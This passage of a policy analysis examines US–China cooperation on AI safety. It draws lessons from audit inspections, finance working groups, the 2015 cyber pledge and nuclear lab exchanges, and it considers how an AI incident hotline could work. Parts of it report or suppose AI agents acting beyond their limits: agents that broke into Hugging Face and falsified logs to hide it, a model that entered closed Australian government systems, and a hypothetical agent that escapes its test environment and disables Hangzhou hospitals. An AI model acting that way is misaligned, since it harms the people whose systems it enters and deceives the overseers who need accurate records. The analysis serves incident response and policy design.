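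The board then tested whether China would comply. It sent more than 30 staff, over twice the usual number, to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The inspectors examined eight audits, deliberately including kinds China had previously withheld, such as audits of large state-owned companies. They also requested two document transfers, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, to see whether the authorities would meet the deadlines. The authorities met both, according to the PCAOB's December fact sheet, and on 15 December the board withdrew its earlier finding.

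The inspectors got access, but they found numerous potential deficiencies in the audits, as they often do on a first visit. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, also qualified his praise, saying that China had proved its compliance "at least in 2022", in a statement reproduced by CCH (2022). The access was still producing results in July 2025, when the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, over work that included audits of Luckin Coffee, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

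Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). She was thanking Congress, but the order of events supports her claim. China had resisted ordinary requests for more than a decade, then signed the protocol about eight months after the board's first finding. Trust between regulators may have helped them draft the protocol, but it had not been enough to secure an agreement before then.

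Beijing also reduced what it had at stake. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. New Chinese listings in the United States have since become rare. UDN reported in September 2026 that only three companies had completed one that year, the fewest in two decades. A threat to bar Chinese companies from US exchanges will be weaker if fewer of them want to list there.

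No public evidence connects this agreement to the later AI talks. Its terms would still be a demanding template for inspecting AI laboratories, with outside testers choosing which AI models to examine, seeing the full test records and interviewing staff. Beijing would surely ask for the same access to American laboratories. It had little basis for such a request in the audit case, because Chinese companies had chosen to raise money in New York.

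Washington would also struggle to find an equivalent threat. Under the 2020 law, Chinese companies could keep their listings if Beijing allowed inspections. Chip controls, by contrast, are meant to slow China's AI development, and a Chinese laboratory that passed every safety test would still be a competitor. The controls would give Beijing no reason to allow inspections unless Washington offered to relax them in return.

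### The Financial Working Group

The Financial Working Group relied much less on threats. Fortune (2023) reported that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and He Lifeng set it up in September 2023, along with a group on wider economic policy, and that Yellen wanted the two groups to be "a durable channel of communication". The US Treasury and China's central bank ran the financial group, which reported to Yellen and He.

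By April 2024 its members had rehearsed their response to the failure of a large bank and planned more simulations, according to Reuters' *U.S., China to hold more financial shock exercises, Yellen says* (2024). They also started a joint exchange on money laundering that month. In June and July specialists worked through the closure of a hypothetical global bank and discussed how financial firms keep operating during disruptions.

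In Shanghai that August, the U.S. Treasury and China's central bank exchanged letters on coordinating in times of financial stress. They also exchanged named contacts for emergencies, including "operational resilience issues", according to the Treasury's *READOUT*. The Belt and Road Portal's *China-U.S. financial working group holds fifth meeting* also describes lists of contacts for financial stress and operational risks. Because the American and Chinese accounts match, they are better evidence than many of the two countries' claims about AI.

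AI does not appear in the Treasury's readout of that meeting or of the sixth meeting, held in Washington in October 2024. Leaving it out was a choice of agenda, since finance officials can discuss AI when they want to. A similar US–British working group compared approaches to AI in financial services, according to the Treasury.

The official AI talks of that period went badly by comparison. The two governments held their first session in Geneva in May 2024, and the Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao later described it as making AI a standing item in their dialogue (Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). But they held no further formal AI dialogue for two years, as his colleague Xiao Qian (2026) pointed out in *Foreign Policy*. The finance group met at least twice in the months after Geneva and produced its letters and contact lists. If cooperation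 spread by itself, it would probably have reached the AI talks in those months.

A supporter of the economic channel could answer that different officials handled the subjects in 2024, when diplomats and White House officials were responsible for AI. He Lifeng now leads China's side of both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. The planned incident channel also resembles the contact lists exchanged in Shanghai, and He Lifeng could plausibly have suggested copying them. But emergency contacts are a common idea, and neither government has said where the idea for this channel came from.

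The working group format has spread within finance. Britain and China held the first meeting of their own Financial Working Group in Beijing on 31 January 2026, with China's central bank again in the lead, according to HM Treasury's *First UK-China Financial Working Group Joint Readout* (2026). A working group is much easier to copy from one set of financial regulators to another than into AI, because the officials do similar jobs and already know how to recognise a failing bank.

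### The Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee

American and Chinese regulators also meet in two larger bodies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks, including how much capital they should hold against losses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009, monitors risks to the whole financial system. China joined both that year, after a crisis that began with American mortgages and damaged trade worldwide.

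Neither body can make law, so their standards depend on each country's regulators to put them into effect. The Basel Committee partly makes up for this by sending reviewers from other members to compare a country's rules with the agreed text and publish a grade. Reviewers graded China's bank capital rules "compliant" in 2013 and the American rules "largely compliant" in 2014. Both governments let foreign reviewers publicly grade their domestic rules, but neither has accepted anything similar for its AI companies.

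The bodies also supplied terms for the bilateral exercises. The hypothetical bank in the summer 2024 exercise was a "global systemically important bank", a category that the FSB and the Basel Committee had defined in 2011 and that covers large banks in both countries. The Treasury and the Chinese central bank could therefore rehearse its failure without first arguing about which banks mattered. AI negotiators have yet to define an incident, and shared terms could make their cooperation easier too.

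The financial bodies have begun to deal with AI, but only where it affects finance. The FSB's report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that many banks might come to depend on the same few suppliers and that similar models could push traders in the same direction at once. It also covered cyberattacks and faulty models. These problems arise from how banks use AI, so a regulator can address them without knowing whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon.

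### The promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. The two leaders also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline.

The United States again applied pressure first. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and by the summer of 2015 the US government was preparing economic sanctions. Before an upcoming state visit, Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to settle the matter.

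The security company FireEye found in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had dropped sharply. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The criminal charges and Xi's campaign to tighten control of the armed forces may have contributed. The agreement probably reinforced a change that was already under way.

The agreement did not last. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking it, and prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign that had reached companies through the firms managing their computer networks. Beijing denied the accusations. The two countries were by then in a tariff war, which reduced both what Washington could offer for compliance and what Beijing stood to lose by breaking the agreement. Elly Rostoum's view that the agreement is mostly gone is hard to dispute.

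The wording of the 2015 US–China pledge against commercial cyber-theft outlasted the restraint it called for. G20 leaders adopted a similar promise in November 2015, and China made comparable agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada. Negotiators can evidently reuse the wording, but doing so does not recreate the pressure that made the original parties take it seriously.

### The nuclear laboratories

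The exchanges between US and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s are the closest precedent for talks between AI testers. From the middle of the decade, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with China's main weapons laboratory and other institutes. They kept to unclassified subjects, such as how to guard and accurately count nuclear material and how to verify arms control agreements. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated a joint system for protecting and tracking nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

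Supporters can point to the treaty banning nuclear tests, which China signed in September 1996, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Chinese scientists who had discussed verification with Americans were better able to advise their government on it. But China had just finished a series of tests and faced heavy international pressure to stop, so these discussions were at most one influence among several.

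American politics ended the programme. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing nuclear weapons designs, and Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Specialists at Stanford disputed much of the report, and prosecutors eventually dropped all but one of the 59 charges against Lee, but by then the exchanges had stopped. A meeting of AI testers could come under the same suspicion even if nobody passed on a secret.

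The two governments later resumed some of this cooperation, on protecting nuclear material, and in 2016 they opened a training centre for it in Beijing. Specialists had kept their skills, and both countries still wanted to keep such material from terrorists. But the centre opened almost 18 years after the demonstration, and frontier models change within months.

### Shenzhen as a possible sixth case

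Bessent's announcement that Trump and Xi want humans involved in major military actions could be the first sign that cooperation in the economic channel is carrying over to AI safety. That depends on whether the understanding came out of that channel or Trump and Xi reached it themselves and Bessent only announced it.

There is some evidence that cooperation in finance carries over to AI safety. Finance officials held the first AI dialogue two months before Shenzhen, and Bessent had already put human judgment on the agenda in his speech of 10 November. In a call on 6 November, according to Xinhua, he and He Lifeng had discussed carrying out the agreements the presidents made in Beijing and Washington. The AI dialogue was one of those agreements, but Xinhua's report does not mention AI, so the call shows only that the two men had an opportunity to prepare the subject.

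The AI talks may have come from the two leaders rather than from the finance channel. Xiao wrote that Trump and Xi agreed in May to start the official AI talks, months before the finance officials held a session. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) described the September round as guided by the two presidents' consensus. Chinese reports use that phrase routinely, but here it fits the order of events. Frudd reported that after Shenzhen, Trump said of AI regulation, "I spoke to President Xi about it". Bessent credited both presidents.

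The understanding on nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024 is the strongest evidence against a special role for finance, because finance officials were not running the AI talks at the time. China had already called for keeping weapon systems under human control in a December 2021 position paper on military AI, so Xi could have accepted the idea from any American who raised it.

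Bessent's account makes it unlikely that the understanding was linked to other issues. When he announced it in an interview, he said it had "nothing to do with competition" and defended tighter limits on China's remote access to chips, according to The Straits Times. He mentioned no concession to China in return.

On the public evidence, the leaders probably made the decision, and Bessent may have prepared it. The case that the economic channel contributed would be stronger if Bessent and He were shown to have exchanged a draft before the summit. Even then, the channel would have helped through Bessent's access to Trump. No tariff cut or banking exercise is known to have made it easier to agree on weapons.

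### Which routes have support

Issue linkage has the strongest record of changing what Beijing does. The threat to delist Chinese companies led Beijing to open their audit files, and the threat of sanctions came before its promise on hacking. These cases give Mitrany little support, because he expected results to grow out of useful joint work, whereas Washington got them by threatening a loss. In both cases the United States also asked for one identifiable thing and could drop the penalty if Beijing agreed, an offer it has not made on AI safety.

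There is good evidence that shared terms help cooperation within a single field. Regulators used the definition of a globally important bank in their exercises, and the sentence on commercial hacking spread from the United States and China to the G20. Standards committees have also given the two countries shared terms for AI management, since both adopted the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 42001. The AI dialogue has not yet publicly shown signs of borrowing that vocabulary, but trying this would take little effort and would not require friendly relations.

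Procedures also carry over, mostly between people who do the same kind of work. The British and Chinese finance officials had an existing format to follow, and nuclear specialists returned to familiar methods after a long break. The incident channel may become the first case of procedures carrying over from finance to AI. If it opens with named contacts, regular exercises and an exchange of letters, it will be fairly clear that it was modelled on the Financial Working Group.

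Personal trust is the hardest route to judge. He Lifeng has dealt with two American Treasury secretaries and now also handles AI, so his experience could matter a great deal. But outsiders cannot see whether he believes Bessent, and they could not tell an agreement that trust had made possible from one that both governments wanted anyway.

The expert communities that Peter Haas described exist around these talks. American and Chinese economists and business leaders held the 30th round of their Track 2 economic dialogue in Shanghai in April 2026 (Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai*, 2026). Charlene Barshefsky, who led the American side, chairs the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which hosted Bessent's November speech. In October 2025 another Track 2 group, on the digital economy, discussed AI and proposals for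 more contact between the governments, according to a joint text published by the National Committee (2025). These people clearly have access to officials. It is less clear that they agree on what makes a frontier model dangerous, and Haas thought experts needed that kind of agreement before they could bring governments together.

Five cases cannot rule out that cooperation in finance carries over to AI, because a finance official may have given a colleague useful advice that nobody recorded. But supporters of the economic channel have no completed example of the carry-over they expect, so they should present it as a hope.

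### Why finance was easier

Banks in different countries owe each other money, so one failure can cause losses abroad within hours. Each government therefore gains when the other supervises its banks well. Some AI accidents would also hurt both countries, especially an attack on payment systems or an agent that nobody could stop. But a government that slows its AI laboratories for safety may fall behind its rival, a risk it doesn't face when it makes its banks hold more capital.

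Banks also report their loans, losses and capital at fixed intervals, in categories regulators have used for years, and auditors check the accounts. An inspector from Washington can read an auditor's working papers in Hong Kong and spot a missing step. AI laboratories have no common set of tests that would let an outsider check their work in the same way.

Financial regulators also have the legal power to demand documents and to fine or close a company. The PCAOB, for example, could end Centurion's work for American-listed companies. Chinese regulators have considerable power over AI companies too, but the American office that tests AI models depends largely on developers' cooperation.

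Conditions in finance and AI safety are most alike where AI threatens the financial system. A bank would have records of an AI-enabled attack, and regulators could order it to hand them over. The US Treasury and China's central bank exchanged contacts for operational emergencies in 2024. If they have kept those lists up to date, they could use them to respond to such an attack without waiting for the AI dialogue to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

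## Who can commit each government, and how an incident alert would work

Bessent and He Lifeng can agree that their governments will warn each other about AI accidents, but neither man runs an agency that would detect one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September agreement, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In both capitals, few officials have both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to give orders. The two presidents may therefore agree to cooperate and then find that no office on either side can carry out the agreement.

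The main precedent is the Geneva session of May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Asia Society thinks the channel ended mainly because generalists ran it. A simpler possible cause is the change of US president. Trump took office eight months later and might have dropped talks run by engineers just as quickly.

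### Testers and decision-makers in Washington

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, has more experience evaluating frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it examine their models under voluntary arrangements, but it cannot stop a release. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the office to pause publication of its evaluations. A Chinese tester who wanted to compare results with CAISI would be dealing with an office that needs permission to publish its own.

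The Energy Department's experience is narrower. Since April 2024 its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, has worked with the national laboratories in a top-secret setting to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. According to Asia Society, no other part of the government had made classified testing a regular practice.

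The agencies with more power have other jobs. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has tried to take the lead on frontier models, but his office coordinates network defence, which is only part of the problem. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more influence and knows about AI, but it is an intelligence agency. On 8 September the NSA and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing called the accusation groundless. NSA experts would be useful to an American delegation, but Chinese officials would find it hard to work with them.

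An executive order of 2 June 2026 was meant to bring some of these agencies together. It encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, so that security agencies and CAISI can test how well it carries out cyberattacks. The benchmark used to decide which models qualify is secret, because publishing it could reveal what American hackers can do. American negotiators trying to agree with China on what counts as a dangerous model would therefore have to leave out their own government's definition.

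The Treasury does not normally play a large part in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part. The trade bodies he helped to set up will not supply the AI expertise the Treasury lacks. The Board of Trade is restricted to "non-sensitive goods", which seems to leave AI, advanced chips and military technology "outside the room", according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

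### Testers and decision-makers in Beijing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data security, has more legal power over AI companies than any American agency. It requires developers to register generative AI services and to complete security assessments for large language models. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. He can keep a product off the Chinese market, but much of the CAC's attention goes to the political content a product might produce.

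Research institutions have most of the relevant testing skill. Several of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that Chinese scientists and institutes unveiled in February 2025. The network does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, so CAISI could not easily partner with it.

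The Chinese document most useful to negotiators is probably the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee and China's computer emergency centre issued in September 2025 under CAC guidance. It covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and sets out a system for grading risks. American officials could mark, line by line, where they agree with it, without asking China to reveal anything new.

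He Lifeng oversees finance, domestic commerce, monetary policy and the trade talks with Washington. As a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, the Party's top group of leaders, he outranks ministers, but he ranks below Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, who belong to the smaller committee above the Politburo. Cai, Xi's chief of staff, supervises the CAC through a Party commission, and Ding handles science and technology policy. The armed forces follow AI through their own commission and report separately. Asia Society concludes that the officials who never meet the Americans may matter more than those who do.

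### What each set of officials could promise

The table lists possible commitments and the bodies that would have to carry them out. The assignments are based on the agencies' known duties, because neither government has published a division of labour for the AI dialogue.

| Undertaking | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting dates; emergency contacts for banks | Treasury | He Lifeng's office; central bank |
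| Warnings about hospitals, power grids or websites | Cyber and intelligence agencies, with information from developers | CAC, police and state security |
| Exchange of test methods | CAISI; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Testing institutions, with official approval |
| Compulsory tests before release | Congress | CAC |
| Human approval of strikes; calls about faulty military systems | Pentagon and armed forces | Central Military Commission |

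Finance officials could deliver only the first row on their own. They could negotiate the next three if the responsible agencies sent people and accepted the result. For the last row, they could at most pass a sentence from one president to the other, as Bessent seems to have done after Shenzhen, and the military would then have to work out what it means.

Asia Society expects any useful arrangement to take at least one or two years and to have several layers. Expert bodies would compare how they evaluate models, security and diplomatic officials would supervise them, and the governments would agree on a few narrow measures to build confidence. The talks would begin with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both sides already fear. They would reach loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better versions of themselves) only in the most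 optimistic case.

The proposal names cybersecurity as one of the first subjects, though it also describes the field as particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the theft of intellectual property. Biological, radiological and nuclear risks look easier, since neither government wants a third party to acquire such weapons, and testers therefore have good reason to start there. But an incident channel must deal with whatever incidents occur, and the AI accidents that alarmed both governments in 2026 were break-ins to computer systems.

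### The incident channel so far

The September agreement left the channel's design open. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had one sentence on the channel. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted that neither government had said which agency would use it. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had spent little time on AI, and most of that time on his new name for AI.

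Bessent has described the threshold for an alert in two ways. In September he proposed notices about AI incidents that could threaten national security, The Straits Times reported. By November he was referring to "serious incidents". A failure that closed a provincial hospital for a day would be serious, but an official could reasonably deny that it threatened national security.

Experts disagree about the threshold too. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on incidents that do grave damage, whether physical or economic. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident.

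EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a message and Chan's probably would not. Triolo's version would produce more messages, most of them about minor matters, and each would embarrass an American or Chinese company. But staff who exchange routine notices every month would know how the line works when a serious one arrives. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case for a "habit of talking".

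The two governments could use both thresholds, exchanging a monthly list of minor break-ins and calling each other immediately when an incident harms people or essential services.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that some incidents would be accidents or unexpected behaviour during research and others would be deliberate attacks using AI. If either kind affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, she would expect the news to reach both presidents quickly. The cause matters for deciding who should take the call, but the caller will often not know it yet.

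Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggested that the system could include warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world. A rule that broad would require Washington to notify Beijing of a break-in at an Australian ministry, possibly before Australia had decided what to tell its own public.

Triolo says two steps would have to come first. Each government would need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on when to tell each other about them. The first step matters because a government cannot warn anyone about an accident that a company has not reported to it.

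### A hospital in Hangzhou

Suppose a California laboratory is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes the test environment. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday in Hangzhou, which is 8 p.m. on Monday in Washington, it shuts down a hospital group's patient records and pharmacy systems. Nurses start writing prescriptions by hand, surgeons postpone operations, and the hospital's technicians assume that criminals will soon demand a ransom.

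China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set short deadlines. The operator of a critical network must report a significant incident to the police and its sector's regulator within an hour. If the incident is major, the regulator has half an hour to inform the national authorities. Operators of other networks have four hours to report to the provincial cyberspace office, which has one more hour to inform the CAC. Beijing would therefore know by lunchtime or soon afterwards that the hospitals were in trouble, but not that an American AI agent was responsible.

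The laboratory might not know either. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier.

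California's SB 53 gives a laboratory 15 days after it learns of a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the laboratory has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident may cause more delay than the deadline. The law covers loss of control over a frontier model when it causes death or bodily injury. While the Hangzhou doctors are coping and no patient has been harmed, the company's lawyers could argue that it has nothing to report. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Falsified logs might meet that test, but lawyers could spend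 days deciding whether they do.

The table's first column of times assumes everyone acts as fast as they reasonably could. The second assumes the laboratory needs as long as OpenAI did in July, and that everyone then takes all the time the law allows.

| Step | Acting fast | Taking the time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital systems fail | Hour 0 | Hour 0 |
| Hospital reports to Chinese authorities | Hour 1 | Hour 4 |
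| National authorities in Beijing know | Hour 1.5 | Hour 5 |
| Laboratory realises its agent did it | Hour 3 | Day 9 |
| Laboratory tells an American authority | Hour 4 | Day 24 |
| Washington decides and sends an alert | Hour 8 | No deadline |
| Beijing replies | Hour 9 | No known duty |

If the 24-hour rule applied, it would bring the laboratory's report forward to day 10. The report could still go to a state or local authority. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, but SB 53 sets no deadline for doing so, and the office has no reason to think of sending them to the Treasury, which leads the talks with China.

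#### Deciding to send the message

Washington would probably need more than four hours to decide. Someone at the laboratory would first have to reach an official who understands the problem. CAISI is the natural choice because it already works with five leading developers, but it has no authority to contact the Chinese government about an emergency. The cyber agencies would want to confirm the facts. Intelligence officers would ask whether the alert revealed how the United States monitors Chinese networks, and lawyers would ask whether it admitted liability. If these people had not met before the accident, China would find out what had happened before they reached agreement.

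The governments could shorten this by each naming a duty officer in advance and letting that person send a first message without clearance. The message need only contain what a hospital technician can use. It should say that an AI agent from an American company appears to be in the network and that no government ordered the intrusion. It should also say when the agent got in, whether it is still active and which addresses to block. The company's name could wait, as could the explanation of how the agent escaped, which the laboratory probably would not yet have.

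A useful reply from Beijing would confirm that someone had read the message and report whether patients were in danger and whether blocking the addresses had worked. The two sides should also agree in advance on a deadline for replying, because the sender cannot tell what silence means. The duty officer might be busy, or the message might have reached the army.

#### When the victim knows first

In both columns of the table, Beijing learns of the damage before Washington does. Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to report incidents involving its own models, which assumes that the reporting government learns of them first. In July, though, the victim announced the attack before the developer understood its role. Chinese investigators who traced the Hangzhou traffic to rented servers in Virginia would want to ask Washington whether an American company's agent was responsible.

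The channel should therefore carry questions as well as alerts. A duty to answer questions within a few hours might be more useful than a duty to volunteer information, because it would also help when the developer had noticed nothing. To meet this duty, an American official would need the night-time telephone numbers of the leading laboratories and the authority to make them check their systems. The Straits Times listed the lack of a role for private companies among the doubts about the alert plan, and their absence would do the most harm when a government had to answer a question quickly.

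If a Chinese AI agent caused an accident in an Ohio hospital instead, China's short reporting deadlines might not help, because its cybersecurity rules apply to the operators of networks that suffer an incident. A laboratory in Beijing whose own computers were working normally could plausibly say it had nothing to report. Neither country has closed this gap, but each could do so without a treaty by requiring its developers to report serious harm their agents cause abroad.

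### If Beijing suspects an attack

Everything so far assumes that the Chinese authorities believe the alert. They might not if the Hangzhou hospitals also treated officers from a nearby military headquarters and Trump had approved an arms sale to Taiwan the day before. State security officers would then take over from the CAC. They would treat the agent's code as evidence of American methods and would not want to discuss it with Washington. An alert saying that a private company had lost control of its software would sound like a government's cover story for an attack.

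A real attacker could also provide much of the help an honest sender would. If the Americans gave Chinese technicians a way to stop the agent and it worked, this would prove only that they knew what the agent was. Timing is better evidence, because an attacker would be unlikely to send a message before Beijing had traced the traffic, when it would gain more by keeping quiet. If the message arrived two days after a public accusation, it would be very weak evidence. Fast reporting by developers therefore makes the government's explanation more believable, as well as helping the hospital.

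Washington could make its alert somewhat more credible by having the laboratory preserve its records from the first hour and offering to show Chinese specialists part of them. The laboratory would object, because the records would show how its agent works. If the agent had attacked several networks at once, including American ones, that would be more persuasive than any document, but it would be outside anyone's control.

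Beijing would have to decide whether to answer while it was still unsure what had happened, and a reply might seem to accept the American account. It would be worth agreeing now on standard wording that acknowledges a message but reserves judgement. Either government could then reply within the first hour without committing itself to anything, though Beijing might still mistake an accident for an attack.

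If the damage reached military systems, the AI channel would no longer be enough. The officers who run the existing military hotline would also have to be involved, so they would need to know about the AI channel in advance.

A third possibility is that a criminal gang deliberately uses an American model in an attack, although the developer has not lost control of the model and the US government is not responsible. This counts as an attack in Sisson's scheme, but the right response is a police investigation. The first message should therefore state what the sender knows about the cause and how sure it is, and a later message should correct it if necessary.

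### Which broken promises would show

A government can rely on another's promise more easily if it would notice a breach. Officials have publicly mentioned four commitments, which differ greatly in how easy they are to check. They appear here from easiest to hardest.

| Commitment | What the other government would notice | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange test methods by a set date | Nothing arrives, or the document is obviously empty | Whether laboratories use the methods |
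| Send alerts and answer questions | No reply; no warning before damage on its own territory | Accidents that leave no trace abroad |
| Test frontier models before release | A release before an agreed waiting period has ended | How hard the testers tried |
| Keep humans in major military decisions | Very little before a war | Almost everything |

Exchanging methods comes first because each side would know on the due date whether the other had delivered. Washington could draw on the work of the Energy Department and Anthropic, which built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other American developers through an industry group. They can describe how such a filter works without revealing the secret knowledge behind it.

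A promise to report every incident would be only partly checkable, which makes it weaker than a promise to answer every question within three hours, where almost any breach would be visible. The Hangzhou hospitals would know that they had been attacked and had received no alert. But if an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese server, copied nothing and left, Beijing would have no such evidence.

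Testing before release is less visible, and the two countries have different rules for it. China already requires security assessments, so Washington could ask whether a particular model had completed one. Because the American review is voluntary, Washington could promise only to encourage tests.

The military commitment comes last in the table because an outside government could hardly check it in peacetime. Commitments lower in the table generally might prevent more harm. Governments that wanted quick evidence of good faith would start at the top, but they would still need some other basis for trusting each other on the military commitment.

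### Research on checking AI agreements

Researchers have begun to work out how one country could check another's AI development directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. If one approach failed or someone got around it, the others might still reveal the breach.

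Such a system could help with the third commitment. Serving a frontier model to millions of users takes a lot of computing power, so inspectors with reliable monitoring might notice if a laboratory put one into wide use before the tests were finished. The authors warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary technologies, so negotiators could not write them into an agreement in 2027.

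Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2025) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They accept that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors who can examine the machines in a data centre depend less on verification features built into the chips. American inspectors read working papers in Hong Kong under the 2022 audit agreement, which shows that Beijing will sometimes admit foreigners when it has enough to lose.

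Access to AI laboratories would be harder to secure. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers say nobody can properly assess a model without access to it, and people in Washington easily interpret this as a request for American technology. An inspector who can tell whether a laboratory has trained a forbidden model can usually also learn something about how it trains permitted ones. Chip-based monitoring has a similar problem, because each country would have to trust devices that the other's companies might have designed.

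These methods would not have helped in Hangzhou, because they suit large, fixed installations, while a single agent can do its damage from a few rented servers. They also would not show whether an officer approved a strike, since the software in a drone may run on one small chip that no foreigner will see. Methods that rely on people cover more cases, because an engineer or an officer may know what happened in either one. But a Chinese engineer who told an American inspector about a skipped safety test could face prosecution for revealing state secrets, so those methods would work only if both governments first agreed to protect the people who talk.
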